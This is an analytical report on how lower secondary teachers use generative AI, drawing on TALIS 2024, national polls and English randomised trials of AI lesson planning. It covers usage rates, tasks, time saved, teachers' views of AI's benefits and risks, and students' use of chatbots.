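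The effect of sampling is harder to judge. TALIS used random samples, and in most systems a large majority of the selected teachers answered. Commercial polls such as Morning Consult's and YouGov's are typically done online with people who have signed up to answer surveys. These people are presumably more comfortable with technology than the average teacher, which would raise the figures for AI use. The published margins of error (plus or minus 3 points for Morning Consult's educators) don't account for this, since they cover only random sampling error. TALIS was also almost entirely online, so its figures could be slightly inflated in the same way, particularly in systems where many teachers did not respond.

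The two surveys gave very different figures for Estonia, though both are probably sound. In the survey that Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal cite, 53% of about 4,000 teachers used AI. In TALIS, Estonia was slightly below the OECD average, so its figure was at most 36%, based on 3,339 teachers and an overall response rate of 87%. Sampling error could explain only 2 or 3 points of the gap, which is at least 17 points. Growth in AI use may well explain some of it if the national survey came later, possibly as late as 2025. School level may also have played a part. Estonia has only about 8,900 lower secondary teachers, so a survey that reached 4,000 teachers may have included other levels. Without the same question at two dates, the figures can't show that use rose from about a third to a half.

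### What has grown since 2024

The best evidence of growth comes from surveys that put similar questions to similar samples at different times, and RAND's panel is the clearest example. *AI Use in Schools Is Quickly Increasing but Guidance Lags Behind* (Doss et al., 2025) reports that the share of English, maths and science teachers who used AI rose from 25% in 2023–24 to 53% in 2025. The 2025 figure uses a slightly broader description of use ("for school" instead of for planning or teaching), which may have added a few points but probably doesn't explain the whole 28-point rise.

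American teachers' use of AI roughly doubled in the year after they answered TALIS. When the Outlook came out in January 2026, its editorial stated that 37% of teachers "already use" generative AI, but the TALIS data were by then out of date for the United States and very likely for other countries too. Nobody has repeated the TALIS question across the OECD, so it is unknown how far out of date they are. The American growth rate may not apply to France or Japan, where fewer than 20% of teachers had used AI in 2024. Those countries may have caught up since, or they may have stayed behind for the same reasons that kept use low before.

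In the United States the growth then seems to have stopped, at least in the share of teachers who use AI at all. Langreo (2026), in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*, reported in November that educators' use "has held steady over the past year", according to the research centre of the trade newspaper Education Week. Gallup found that 60% of teachers used AI in 2024–25 and 59% of educators did in 2025–26, a difference well within sampling error. The groups differ slightly, but if school leaders use AI more than teachers do, switching from teachers to educators should have raised the second figure. The plateau is fairly convincing because two separate organisations found it.

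How to interpret the plateau depends on which estimate is right. If about 60% of American teachers use AI, growth has stopped with four in ten still not using it, and something other than a lack of time to discover it must be holding them back. If the figure is closer to 85%, most teachers who were ever likely to try AI have already done so, and a plateau is to be expected. The Gallup and RAND surveys, whose questions cover work-related AI use within a set period, are the closest in wording to TALIS and probably the better guide, and both support the lower figure.

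British teachers' use of AI appears to have kept growing during the same year. YouGov polled 1,033 of them for a report published in August 2026 by Bett, an education technology trade show. *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that about 80% used AI regularly, double the share a year earlier, but that only about a third of the users said they worked fewer hours as a result. The headline of *Teachers' use of AI soars* (2026), an article in Tes, a British magazine for teachers, also reports growth. The summary in TechRadar's *Teachers are getting more comfortable using AI* says that around 80% of teachers use AI at work, but omits the word "regularly".

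Regular use is a stricter test than a single use in 12 months, so on wording alone the British figure should be lower than one from TALIS, but it is more than twice the OECD average. Including primary teachers would normally lower the figure, so school level doesn't help to explain the gap either. The most natural explanation is that use really increased, though the online panel may also have raised the figure. It is impossible to say how much of the gap already existed in 2024, because the United Kingdom did not take part in TALIS that year. Unlike the OECD's survey, the poll also had a commercial interest behind it, and Illingworth draws attention to who paid for it and what they sell. That is a reason to want a second survey before relying on a doubling in a single year, though it does not make the result wrong.

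The British and American results may also conflict less than they seem to, because regular use can double while the share of teachers who have used AI at all hardly changes. A teacher who tried a chatbot twice in 2025 and used it every week in 2026 would be a new user in a survey of regular use, but a user in both years in a survey of any use. Gallup's 2025 results are consistent with this possibility, since 60% of American teachers had used AI during the year but only about half of those used it weekly. TALIS measures only any use, so it would miss this kind of growth in every country it covers, even if the OECD repeated the question every year.

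## What teachers used AI for, and whether it saved time

Teachers who had used AI by 2024 had mostly used it to read up on a topic or plan lessons. About a quarter of them, or roughly 9% of all lower secondary teachers, had used it to mark students' work. The OECD did not ask whether using AI saved time. Two randomised trials in England suggest that AI shortens lesson planning, but most British teachers who use AI say they work no fewer hours than before.

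### The tasks

The questionnaire listed eight uses of AI. The table shows the seven that the OECD discusses in the TALIS report or in its country note on Chile. The TALIS report gives exact averages only for the two most common and two least common uses, so the table gives a range for the others. For Chile, the OECD gives figures for the top three and bottom three, so the others must fall between 41% and 46%.

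**What AI users used AI for, lower secondary teachers, TALIS 2024 (% of AI users)**

| Use | OECD average | Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about or summarising a topic | 68 | 81 |
| Generating lesson plans or activities | 64 | 68 |
| Generating text for student feedback or messages to parents | 26 to 64 | 46 |
| Adjusting the difficulty of lesson materials | 26 to 64 | 41 to 46 |
| Supporting students with special education needs | 26 to 64 | 41 |
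| Assessing or marking students' work | 26 | 18 |
| Reviewing data on students' participation or performance | 25 | 24 |

Teachers summarise topics mainly for themselves. A geography teacher might ask a chatbot for a short account of plate tectonics, or for the main points of a long article, and students may never see the result. "Lesson plans or activities" covers anything from a plan for a full hour to five quiz questions, so the 64% of AI users who reported this use did not necessarily have AI plan whole lessons.

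Adjusting difficulty usually means rewriting a text for weaker or stronger readers. This overlaps with supporting students with special needs, who may require a simpler text, and a teacher could answer yes to both. The item on generating text covers both commenting on students' work and writing to their parents, so Chile's 46% can't show how many teachers did each.

Assessing or marking means using AI to evaluate students' work, such as scoring an essay. Writing a test would more naturally count as generating an activity. Reviewing data means looking for patterns in records such as test scores, perhaps to see which students are falling behind.

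### Why preparation leads and marking trails

The TALIS data don't explain this order, because the OECD did not ask AI users why they had not used AI for a particular task. The order seems solid, though, since later British surveys with different questions found much the same one. In the YouGov poll for Bett, 76% of the teachers who used AI used it for lesson resources such as plans and worksheets, 39% for letters and emails to parents, 39% for pupil reports, and only 8% for marking, according to Kenney's *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked', study suggests*.

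*From novelty to normal* (Wespieser, 2026) reports similar results for autumn 2025 from Teacher Tapp, an app that surveys British teachers. Lesson planning was the most common use (54%), followed by quizzes (50%), while only 11% used AI in live lessons. It is unclear whether these percentages include the 12% of teachers who had never used AI, but the order would be the same either way.

Teachers may use AI more for planning lessons than for marking because preparation takes more time, so they have more to gain from speeding it up. On average across the OECD, full-time teachers spend 7.4 hours a week preparing lessons and 4.6 hours marking. But this difference probably doesn't fully explain the gap in AI use. Marking takes 62% as long as preparation, yet teachers who use AI are only 41% as likely to mark with it as to plan lessons with it. In Chile, marking takes 56% as long, and teachers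 who use AI are only 26% as likely to mark with it as to plan with it.

Privacy may also help explain why so few teachers mark with AI, but it is unlikely to be the main reason, at least in Britain. To mark an essay with a chatbot, a teacher has to give it the essay. In *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*, Poet and Aston advise against entering students' personal details into such tools, and therefore against using them to write reports. But nearly five times as many British AI users wrote pupil reports with AI as marked with it. Reports are at least as personal as most classwork, and teachers could leave names out of either.

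The remaining explanations are conjecture. The most plausible is that teachers can check AI's lesson plans more easily than its marking. They can skim a plan and drop the bad parts, but to check a mark they have to read the student's work, which is most of the job of marking. A wrong mark also affects a particular student, who may complain. Some teachers may want to do their own marking because it shows them what the class has understood.

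Technical limits probably mattered in 2024 as well. Many students write on paper, and at the start of that year the free version of ChatGPT could not read a photograph of a page. These limits were probably not the main obstacle, though, because chatbots have improved a lot since then and marking with AI was still uncommon in June 2026, judging by the 8% in the British poll.

### Teachers of younger and older students

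Primary teachers were less likely than lower secondary teachers to use AI, but those who did tended to use it for more of the listed tasks. The largest gaps were in France and the Netherlands. In France, the share of AI users who used it to support students with special needs was 36 percentage points higher among primary teachers, and the share who used it to generate text for student feedback was 32 points higher. In the Netherlands, whose figures the OECD marks with an asterisk, the share who used it to adjust difficulty was 26 points higher among primary teachers.

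Upper secondary teachers who used AI tended, in turn, to use it for fewer of the listed tasks than lower secondary users did. Among AI users, the share who used it to support students with special needs was 19 percentage points lower in Croatia, and the share who used it to adjust difficulty was 11 points lower in Portugal. The only exception the OECD notes is in the Flemish Community of Belgium, where upper secondary users were 9 points more likely to use AI to learn about or summarise a topic.

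The OECD does not explain this either. Primary teachers often have one class for most subjects, so they may have more reason to adapt materials to particular children and write to their parents. Alternatively, where few teachers use AI, those who do may be the keenest and try it for more things. France fits this explanation, since it had the lowest rate of AI use among lower secondary teachers. But a low rate also means that the French task figures come from small groups. With 300 AI users at each level, for example, the gap between the levels would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and more after accounting for the grouping of teachers in schools.

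These gaps are also only among teachers who use AI, and may disappear when all teachers are counted. Suppose 20% of primary teachers and 30% of lower secondary teachers use AI, and 45% of the primary users and 30% of the lower secondary users use it to support students with special needs. The gap among users is 15 percentage points, but 9% of all teachers at each level use AI for this purpose.

### From AI users to all teachers

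Read as a share of all teachers, the OECD's 26% for marking would be almost three times too high. Multiplying by the 36% of teachers who used AI gives estimates for all teachers, here for marking and for summarising a topic:

$$0.36 \times 0.26 \approx 0.09 \qquad\qquad 0.36 \times 0.68 \approx 0.24$$

In Chile, 55% of teachers used AI, and 81% of those used it to learn about or summarise a topic, so 45% of all Chilean teachers used it for this purpose. The table shows how the comparison with the OECD average changes when the percentages are based on all teachers rather than only those who used AI.

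**Estimated share of all lower secondary teachers who used AI for each task, TALIS 2024 (%)**

| Use | OECD average (approximate) | Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about or summarising a topic | 24 | 45 |
| Generating lesson plans or activities | 23 | 37 |
| Assessing or marking students' work | 9 | 10 |
| Reviewing data on students | 9 | 13 |

Among teachers who used AI, 18% in Chile used it for marking, compared with an OECD average of 26%. But a larger share of Chilean teachers used AI, so the share of all teachers who marked with it was about the same as the OECD average. The published task figures cover only AI users, so comparing them alone could wrongly suggest that marking with AI was rarer in Chile.

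The figures in the OECD column are approximate because they are products of averages. Suppose 20% of teachers in one country use AI and 40% of those use it for marking, while in another country 60% use AI and 20% of those use it for marking. Then 8% of all teachers in the first country and 12% in the second mark with AI, an average of 10%. Multiplying the average rates, 40% and 30%, gives 12%, which is too high. The result would be too low if the country with more AI users also had the higher share of users marking with it.

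The exact relationship, where $u$ is the share of teachers in a country who use AI and $t$ is the share of those users who do a given task, is:

$$\overline{u\,t} = \bar{u}\,\bar{t} + \operatorname{cov}(u,t)$$

The covariance is the average, across countries, of each country's distance from the mean for use multiplied by its distance from the mean for marking. In the example, each country is 20 points from the first mean and 10 points from the second, in opposite directions, so the covariance is −2 percentage points.

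The covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, which measure how much countries typically differ. If the standard deviation across the OECD systems is about 13 points for AI use and about 10 for a task share (both are guesses), the error is at most 1.3 points. "About 9%" is therefore a reasonable estimate for marking, but 9.4% would be too precise.

In the British poll, 80% of teachers used AI. The same calculation suggests that about 61% of all teachers used it to make lesson resources in 2026 and about 6% used it for marking. Overall use was more than twice the OECD average for 2024, but marking with AI was no more common than in the OECD figures.

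### A trial of planning time in England

The Outlook cites a 31% cut in planning time from a randomised trial in England. The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) ran the trial for the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials in schools, and one other funder. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 259 science teachers of students aged 11 to 13 at 68 secondary schools, over ten weeks in the summer term of 2024.

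The researchers randomly assigned 34 schools to each of two groups. They asked the 129 teachers in one group to prepare lessons with ChatGPT and gave them an online guide to using it. They asked the teachers in the other group to avoid generative AI. Each week, the teachers recorded in an online diary how long they had spent preparing science lessons for these students.

In weeks six to ten, the ChatGPT group spent an average of 56.2 minutes a week on preparation, 25.3 minutes (31%) less than the comparison group's average of 81.5 minutes.

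The researchers also checked whether faster planning produced worse materials. A panel of science teachers, who did not know the purpose of the project, ranked sample lesson resources from both groups, and the researchers found no evidence of a difference in quality. This evidence is weaker than the evidence that teachers saved time. Poet and Aston, who worked on the trial, point out that teachers sent in fewer resources than hoped and probably chose their best ones. Either problem could have hidden a real difference.

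Teachers spent about two hours a week preparing these lessons at the start of the trial, according to NFER's *Using ChatGPT in lesson preparation*. By the second half, even the teachers without AI spent only 81.5 minutes, perhaps because end-of-year exams had changed their workload or because diaries tend to give lower figures than memory. Without this comparison group, ChatGPT would have appeared to cut planning time by more than half.

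A saving of 25 minutes a week is surprisingly large given how little the teachers used ChatGPT. They typically used it for about a third of their lessons, and then for only one or two activities, such as writing quiz questions. If every lesson took equally long to prepare, that third would have taken about 27 minutes a week without ChatGPT, so the saving would have left only about two minutes a week to plan those lessons.

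A likely explanation is that some lessons took longer to prepare than others. Many teachers already had slides and worksheets for some lessons, so they may have used ChatGPT mainly for those that still needed work. The diaries could also account for part of the difference. Teachers knew which group they were in, and those with ChatGPT may have expected to save time and so recorded less time than they spent. Random assignment doesn't prevent this kind of bias. The Education Endowment Foundation rates the result's security as "high", and the result is good evidence that ChatGPT saved time, but the exact figure of 31% is less certain.

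A second trial, reported in NFER's *Lesson planning using AI lesson assistant, Aila* (2026), also found that AI saved teachers time. Aila is an educational tool from Oak National Academy, which provides free lesson materials in England. The trial took place in autumn 2025 with 464 primary teachers at 108 schools. Teachers in the Aila group spent two and a half hours a week on planning, 49 minutes less than the other teachers, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter*.

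The comparison group in this trial could use any AI tool except Aila. The 49 minutes is therefore the time saved by having Aila rather than whatever teachers would otherwise have used, which for some was probably another chatbot. The saving compared with using no AI could be larger. About one in five teachers in the Aila group never used it.

In both trials, teachers used the tool less as the weeks went by, so it is unclear whether the time savings would last. The savings in both were larger among teachers who were less confident in their subject. Although these teachers may need the help most, they are also the least likely to notice a chatbot's scientific errors.

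Now that so many teachers rely on AI, it may be difficult to run another trial with a comparison group that uses none. The Education Endowment Foundation's next planned trial, *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*, will test guidance on using Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in English colleges from February 2027. Its comparison group will be free to use AI as usual.

### Why working hours have hardly changed

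YouGov's poll for Bett gives the best recent figures on what happens to teachers' total hours. The survey ran from 16 to 29 June 2026, according to Bett's *AI use reaches 80% among teachers in the United Kingdom* (2026). The share of teachers who used AI every week had doubled in a year to about 40%. Illingworth's account of the poll wrongly implied that the share who used it for work at all, which was 80%, had doubled.

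Among teachers who used AI, 35% said they worked fewer hours as a result, 55% said they worked the same hours and 4% said they worked more. Those who reported fewer hours made up about 28% of all teachers. The Government Technology headline *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours* is wrong, since about a third of AI users said it had reduced their hours and 59% said it had not.

These results are consistent with the trials, because a saving on one task can be too small to shorten the week noticeably. Twenty-five minutes is 1% of a 41-hour week, the OECD average for full-time teachers. Even if AI cut the time spent on all lesson preparation by 31%, which nobody has shown, the saving would be about 2.3 hours, or 6% of the week. More than half of the 41 hours is teaching, which a lesson-planning tool does not shorten. In the British poll, 20% of those who used AI daily or weekly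 said they saved one hour a week, and 19% said two.

Some teachers in the ChatGPT trial spent the time they saved on more planning, marking or administration, while others reduced their workload. The diaries covered only science lessons for two year groups, so the trial can't show how many teachers worked a shorter week. The researchers had asked both groups not to prepare more than usual. Without that request, more teachers might have spent the saved time improving their lessons. One teacher who had used ChatGPT to adapt materials for a low-attaining class thought students were "getting a better deal from the same planning time".

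For such teachers, AI is useful even though their hours stay the same. In the British poll, 51% of AI users said that AI had eased their workload, while 35% worked fewer hours. Brenan reports that in the United States, 64% of the educators who used AI (about 38% of all educators surveyed) said it had freed up time for the parts of the job that mattered most to them, though the question was not about working less.

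Each trial also compared the planning time of teachers who used the tool with that of a second group who didn't, while teachers in the poll had to estimate for themselves how AI had changed their hours. They may have overestimated or underestimated the change. For example, a teacher whose school had added new duties might have worked even longer without AI, but would probably have answered that nothing had changed.

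Other demands on teachers' time can outweigh any saving from AI. In Chile, for example, full-time teachers spent 8.7 hours a week preparing lessons in 2024, 2.3 hours more than in 2018, even though about 37% of all teachers had used AI to plan lessons or activities by then. Most of those six years came before ChatGPT, so the increase doesn't show that AI failed to save time. But it does make teachers' hours alone a poor measure of what AI saves them.

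## What teachers think AI does well and what worries them

On average across OECD systems, about half of lower secondary teachers agreed in 2024 that AI helps teachers with lesson plans (53%) and lets them adapt material to students' abilities (52%). More agreed that AI lets students pass off others' work as their own (72%) and that its recommendations may be wrong or inappropriate (66%). These percentages include the roughly two-thirds of teachers who had not used AI in the previous year.

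### The ten statements

The table shows the OECD average for each statement and the education systems with the lowest and highest agreement. Most of the figures come from a chart in the TALIS report, which the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026) reproduces with the averages as numbers. The figures for individual support and privacy come from the text of the TALIS report, which gives the privacy figure only as "around four in ten". A dash means neither the TALIS report's account of the AI results nor the Outlook's overview gives the figure.

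**Agreement with ten statements about AI, lower secondary teachers, TALIS 2024 (% of all teachers)**

| AI... | OECD average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| helps teachers write or improve lesson plans | 53 | France (18) | Viet Nam (91) |
| enables teachers to adapt material to students' abilities | 52 | France | Viet Nam |
| assists teachers in supporting students individually | 40 | – | – |
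| supports students with specific needs | – | – | – |
| helps teachers automate administrative tasks | 45 | French Community of Belgium | Viet Nam |
| enables students to misrepresent others' work as their own | 72 | Viet Nam | New Zealand* |
| makes recommendations that may not be appropriate or correct | 66 | Azerbaijan | Singapore |
| amplifies biases that reinforce students' misconceptions | 42 | Iceland | Korea |
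| jeopardises the privacy and security of student data | about 40 | – | – |
| suggests unsuitable teaching approaches | – | – | – |

Across the six statements for which education systems are named, Viet Nam's teachers were the most likely to agree with three of the benefits and the least likely to agree that AI lets students misrepresent others' work as their own. New Zealand's teachers were the most likely to agree with the misrepresentation statement, but this ranking is uncertain because the OECD marks New Zealand's figures with an asterisk for a higher risk of non-response bias.

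Agreement that AI helps with lesson plans ranged from 18% in France to 91% in Viet Nam, with 31% in Denmark and Finland and 87% in the United Arab Emirates. Teachers in most of these places could use much the same chatbots, so the technology can't explain a gap of 73 percentage points. These percentages must depend heavily on what teachers had tried, what they had heard and how many chose "I don't know".

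On average, teachers' agreement that AI helps was 12 points lower for individual support than for adapting material. The two overlap, since giving a weak reader a simpler text is a form of individual support. Timing may explain the gap. A teacher can rewrite a text with a chatbot the evening before a lesson, but much individual support happens during the lesson, when there is little time to write a prompt and check the result.

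Whether teachers believe AI can help automate administrative work may depend partly on how much of it they have. Teachers in Korea spend over six hours a week on administration, and those in Japan and South Africa almost five, compared with an OECD average of under three. Education International reports that in all three countries, more teachers than average believed AI could help automate this work. Its article doesn't show whether the pattern holds in other education systems.

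Singapore's teachers are the clearest example of enthusiasm for AI combined with doubt about it. The Singapore Ministry of Education's *Singapore Teachers Embrace Digital Technologies and Benefit from Strong Professional Development* (2025), a press release, reports that 82% of the country's teachers agreed that AI helps with lesson plans and 74% that it helps automate administrative tasks. Singapore's teachers were also the most likely of all to agree that AI's recommendations may be inappropriate or wrong, which the press release does not mention.

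### Why the OECD gives both 53% and 57% for lesson plans

The OECD has published three figures for the share of teachers who agreed that AI helps with lesson plans. The text of the TALIS report and of the Outlook gives "around 50%", which is rounded from the 53% in the Outlook's chart, while the OECD's web page for the Outlook gives 57%. The Singapore ministry also gave the OECD average as 53% when the TALIS results came out in October 2025. *Using Generative AI in Education* (Vincent-Lancrin, 2026), a set of slides for a Hong Kong conference in May, still used 53% four months after the Outlook appeared.

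The web page does not explain the 57%. It might be the TALIS average, in which case mean agreement in the 22 systems outside the OECD average would have to be about 62%:

$$\frac{49 \times 57 - 27 \times 53}{22} \approx 62$$

That is believable, given the figures for Viet Nam, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. But the page's figure for misrepresentation (72%) matches the OECD average, so the page would probably be mixing two kinds of average.

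The 57% figure might instead exclude teachers who answered "I don't know". If 7% of teachers gave that answer, excluding them would raise 53% to 57%. But the same exclusion should also have raised the 72% figure, unless almost every teacher had an opinion about misrepresentation. A typing error is at least as likely as either explanation. The 53% figure matches the published chart, so it is the better one to quote.

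### What it means to agree

The statement about misrepresentation concerns what AI makes possible, so the 72% doesn't measure cheating. A teacher could agree with it even if their own students write everything by hand in class. On its web page, the OECD describes the result as a belief that AI "can harm academic integrity". The statement did not mention harm, but most of the teachers who agreed would probably accept that description.

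Teachers' worries about copying are also older than chatbots. In a separate question about digital resources and tools in general, around seven in ten teachers agreed that using them results in students submitting content from the internet as their own work. That is about the same as the 72% for AI, although here teachers were agreeing to a stronger claim, that students actually do this. Much of the worry about copying with AI may therefore reflect years of experience with copying from websites. The comparison doesn't rule out that AI has added to the problem, because teachers in 2024 may have counted chatbots among the digital tools.

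The OECD's summaries also obscure a difference in how strongly the survey's statements are worded. The questionnaire uses "may" in the statement about recommendations but not in those about bias and privacy. The chart label and Education International's article omit "may" from the recommendations statement, while the text of the TALIS report adds it to the other two. The questionnaire's wording probably explains at least some of the gap of about 25 points between agreement with the recommendations statement and agreement with the other two.

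The statement about bias is also hard to interpret because it combines two claims, one about bias and one about misconceptions. In the Outlook, the OECD notes that generative AI tends to reproduce the views in its training data, which come mostly from English-speaking and Western cultures. For example, it typically uses Western names unless the user asks for others. A teacher might have noticed this and still doubt that it reinforces anyone's misconceptions. Another might have seen a chatbot repeat a common algebra mistake and not consider it bias. The 42% who agreed could have had either problem in mind, and some of the others may have rejected only half of the statement.

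All five benefit statements are about AI and teachers in general, so a teacher could agree without having experienced the benefit. On average, 53% of teachers agreed that AI helps with lesson plans, but only about 23% had used it to generate lesson plans or activities in the previous year, so at least 30% agreed without having recently used it this way. In Japan, more than 45% of teachers agreed that AI helps to automate administrative tasks, but fewer than 20% had used AI at all. At least a quarter of Japanese teachers must have based their answer on something other than recent use at work, such as news reports, colleagues or private use.

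The benefit figures therefore measure expectations as much as results. Education International cites the 52% of teachers who agreed that AI makes it possible to adapt material as an example of teachers recognising AI's "tremendous potential to improve education". That goes well beyond the statement they agreed with. A teacher could agree with it and still think that the adapted materials make little difference to what students learn.

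### Teachers who agree with both benefits and dangers

The same teachers rated all ten statements, so the averages show that many of them agreed with both a benefit and a danger. If 53% agreed about lesson plans and 72% about misrepresentation, the smallest possible overlap is:

$$53 + 72 - 100 = 25$$

At least a quarter of teachers therefore agreed with both, and the share could be as high as 53% if everyone who saw the benefit also saw the danger. In Singapore, 82% agreed about lesson plans. Its share agreeing about wrong or inappropriate recommendations was the highest of any system, so it was at least the average of 66%. At least 48% of Singapore's teachers therefore agreed with both.

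A teacher who uses a chatbot to draft quiz questions and deletes the bad ones has good reason to agree both that AI helps with planning and that it makes mistakes. The Educator's *Teachers turn to AI, but doubts linger* reports that most lower secondary teachers in Australia agreed that AI can help with lesson plans and adapting materials. Tao and colleagues combined the statements into one score for benefits and one for risks, and Australia was among the countries where both were relatively high.

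Tao and colleagues found that teachers' answers about the five benefits were highly consistent with one another, as were their answers about the five dangers. A teacher's answer about administrative tasks, for example, may therefore partly reflect a general opinion of AI. Small differences between the averages, such as the one-point difference between lesson plans and adapting material, are not worth interpreting.

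Neither the TALIS report's account of the AI results nor the Outlook's overview compares the answers of teachers who had used AI with those of teachers who hadn't. But the published figures for Singapore show that more than half of the AI users there agreed that AI's recommendations may be wrong or inappropriate. In Singapore, 75% of teachers had used AI and at least 66% agreed with that statement, so at least 41% of all teachers were in both groups. Some of them may have learned from using AI that its advice isn't reliable.

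AI users are probably more positive than non-users about its benefits. In the Estonian survey of about 4,000 teachers that the Outlook cites, one of the strongest predictors of using generative AI was the belief that it has clear practical benefits for teaching. The OECD also found in TALIS that, in every education system, teachers with more positive beliefs about digital tools in general tended to use them more in whole-class teaching, even after accounting for characteristics such as age, gender and school location. It would be surprising if AI were an exception, but the size of the difference between users and non-users is unclear.

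### What students do with AI

Surveys of students give a better idea of how often they let AI do their work. In a Vodafone Foundation survey that the Outlook cites, 31% of students said they used AI outside school, without instructions from a teacher, to get complete solutions to tasks. The survey covered about 7,000 students aged 12 to 17 in Germany, Greece, Portugal, Romania, Spain, Türkiye and the United Kingdom in 2024. The 31% is a share of all students surveyed, except those who did not know or preferred not to answer.

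Among students, 56% used AI for information, 45% for explanations of terms and concepts, 29% for interactive learning material, and 20% to plan and track their learning.

The 31% doesn't measure cheating either, and the share of students who handed in AI's work as their own could be higher or lower. A student might ask for a full solution to check an answer, or to see how to start a similar problem, and never hand it in. But some students may not admit in a survey to taking solutions from AI, and those who ask a chatbot to "explain" a homework question may end up copying the explanation.

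Even so, the survey suggests that the opportunity is part of everyday school life. If the 31% applied to a class of 25, about eight students would be getting complete solutions from AI. Most teachers have several classes, so nearly all would teach some of these students. On this evidence, the 72% of teachers who agreed that AI makes misrepresentation possible were right, and those who disagreed probably underestimated what their students could do.

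Other surveys are consistent with this, though they don't measure dishonesty directly. In an Estonian survey of about 16,000 students in 2024, 74% of lower secondary students and 90% of upper secondary students used AI tools to support their studies. Their most common reasons were to get better scores, make tasks easier and save time. Answering homework questions was among the common uses. Lower secondary students were more likely than older ones to report using AI to check facts, which can mislead them if the chatbot is wrong.

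Students often use AI with their teachers' approval. In the Vodafone Foundation's survey, 48% of students had used ChatGPT, and almost half of those had done so on a teacher's instructions. A rise in the number of students using AI therefore does not mean an equal rise in misconduct.

The differences in teachers' answers by school level fit what surveys show about students' use of AI. In a 2024 Swiss survey, about 8% of primary students used generative AI at least once a week, compared with 30% in lower secondary schools and about half in general upper secondary schools. In TALIS, primary teachers were less likely than lower secondary teachers to agree that AI lets students misrepresent others' work as their own in 12 of the 15 education systems with data for both. Upper secondary teachers were more likely to agree than lower secondary teachers in five of eight systems. Teachers seem to have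 answered partly from what they saw in their own schools, even though the statement was about AI in general.

Primary teachers were also less likely to agree that AI's recommendations may be wrong (in ten education systems) and that it amplifies biases (in nine). They used AI less, so fewer may have come across its mistakes, and more may have answered "I don't know". Their students' habits can't easily explain the difference.

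Students' use of AI has probably grown since teachers answered the survey. According to surveys in the Outlook, between a quarter and a third of secondary students in the United States had used generative AI for schoolwork in 2023, and about half of middle and high school students reported some use of AI tools in 2024. By 2025, about 68% of American 15- to 17-year-olds used chatbots, though not necessarily for school. These surveys asked somewhat different questions, so the exact increase is uncertain.

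### How often AI gets things wrong

Teachers who agreed that AI's recommendations may be wrong were right, since the statement is true if AI makes any mistakes at all. The Outlook explains that generative AI produces answers from probabilities, so it can give a plausible but wrong answer or invent details. It can also answer the same question differently each time. Vincent-Lancrin's slides from May 2026 still list occasional errors as a challenge of AI tutors, and describe them as a feature of the technology that some techniques can reduce but not remove.

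How much the errors matter to teachers depends on how often they occur, how serious they are and how easy they are to notice. There is surprisingly little evidence on this for lesson materials. In the English trial of ChatGPT, the panel found no clear difference in quality, but it ranked finished lesson resources that teachers had already had a chance to correct. Its result therefore shows little about how many mistakes ChatGPT's first drafts contained, and more about what reaches students when a teacher checks the work.

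A chatbot could strengthen a student's misunderstanding, as an example from Australia shows. In Teacher magazine's *AI in the classroom*, an interviewee describes a teacher whose students use ChatGPT to study common misconceptions in mathematics. The chatbot makes a typical mistake with an equation, and the students guide it step by step to the right answer. The teacher then gives the chatbot the same kind of equation with different numbers, and it gets that wrong too.

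This example comes from one classroom and one version of ChatGPT. Newer models are much better at school mathematics, so the exercise might fail today because the chatbot would get the equation right. Still, the example helps explain why a teacher in 2024 might have agreed with the statement about misconceptions. It also shows that errors do less harm when students expect them, since these students learned from correcting the chatbot. A student working alone at home would have had no reason to doubt the first answer.

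Vincent-Lancrin cites a study by Liu and Liang in which generative AI was 6% more accurate than humans at grading a coding assignment and cut grading time by 44%. This is encouraging, but AI may be less accurate at marking a 13-year-old's essay. A grader can often check whether a program does what the assignment requires, whereas two experienced teachers may disagree about a history essay.

The slides also compare the readability of AI and human feedback on student work. GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, wrote feedback that was 1.3 standard deviations more readable than human feedback, and its successor GPT-4 wrote feedback that was 1.8 standard deviations more readable, both very large differences. But readable feedback can still be wrong, and clear writing might even make a mistake harder to notice.

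Students may also trust AI's feedback less than it deserves. In a study by Nazaretsky and colleagues, students rated feedback from generative AI as 0.88 standard deviations less credible than feedback from humans. Vincent-Lancrin points out that feedback works only if students take it seriously. So even accurate AI feedback might help students less than a teacher's comments, a problem that none of the ten statements in TALIS covers.

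None of this evidence gives a general error rate for AI in teaching, and a single rate would not be very useful. Errors in marks are more serious and take longer to find than errors in a list of discussion questions, where a teacher can quickly spot and delete the bad ones. The TALIS statement about "recommendations" covers both kinds of error, as well as errors by older software that suggests exercises to students, so the 66% figure doesn't show which kinds teachers had in mind.

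### What the OECD did not ask

None of the ten statements covers whether AI makes students learn less, although this is the main concern in the Outlook. Misrepresentation is a different problem, because a student can use AI with the teacher's full permission and still learn little. The closest TALIS question is about digital tools in general, and about half of teachers agreed that these can distract students from learning. The share was about eight in ten or more in Australia, Norway (which the OECD marks with an asterisk) and Sweden, but three in ten in Italy and Türkiye.

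The trial in Turkish high schools shows why a question about learning would have been useful. Bastani and colleagues divided about 1,000 mathematics students into three groups for six 90-minute practice sessions. One group used notes and a textbook, one used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and one used a version that avoided giving direct answers. The results below compare each chatbot group with the group without AI.

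| | Correct answers during practice | Closed-book exam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | About the same |

Students who practised with the ordinary chatbot did better while they had it, but worse after it was taken away. Vincent-Lancrin says one reason is that they asked the chatbot for answers and it supplied them. The researchers had given them the chatbot to practise with, so they weren't being dishonest. A teacher who saw only their practice work would have thought they were ahead.

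Access to a chatbot doesn't always have this effect. Kosar and colleagues studied 182 first-year students on a university programming course in Slovenia. One group could use ChatGPT for practical assignments and the other could not, but both did equally well in lab work and mid-term exams. Instructors had made the assignments harder for ChatGPT to solve, and students had to explain and alter their programs in person. University students may differ from 13-year-olds, but the result suggests that a teacher's view of AI could reasonably depend on the kind of work they set.

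The statements also leave out how AI might affect teachers themselves, including their job security, their pay, and their ability to plan lessons well if they let AI do it for them. Vincent-Lancrin's slides list several such risks, including less contact with students, less professional development and less autonomy. TALIS can't show how many teachers share these worries.

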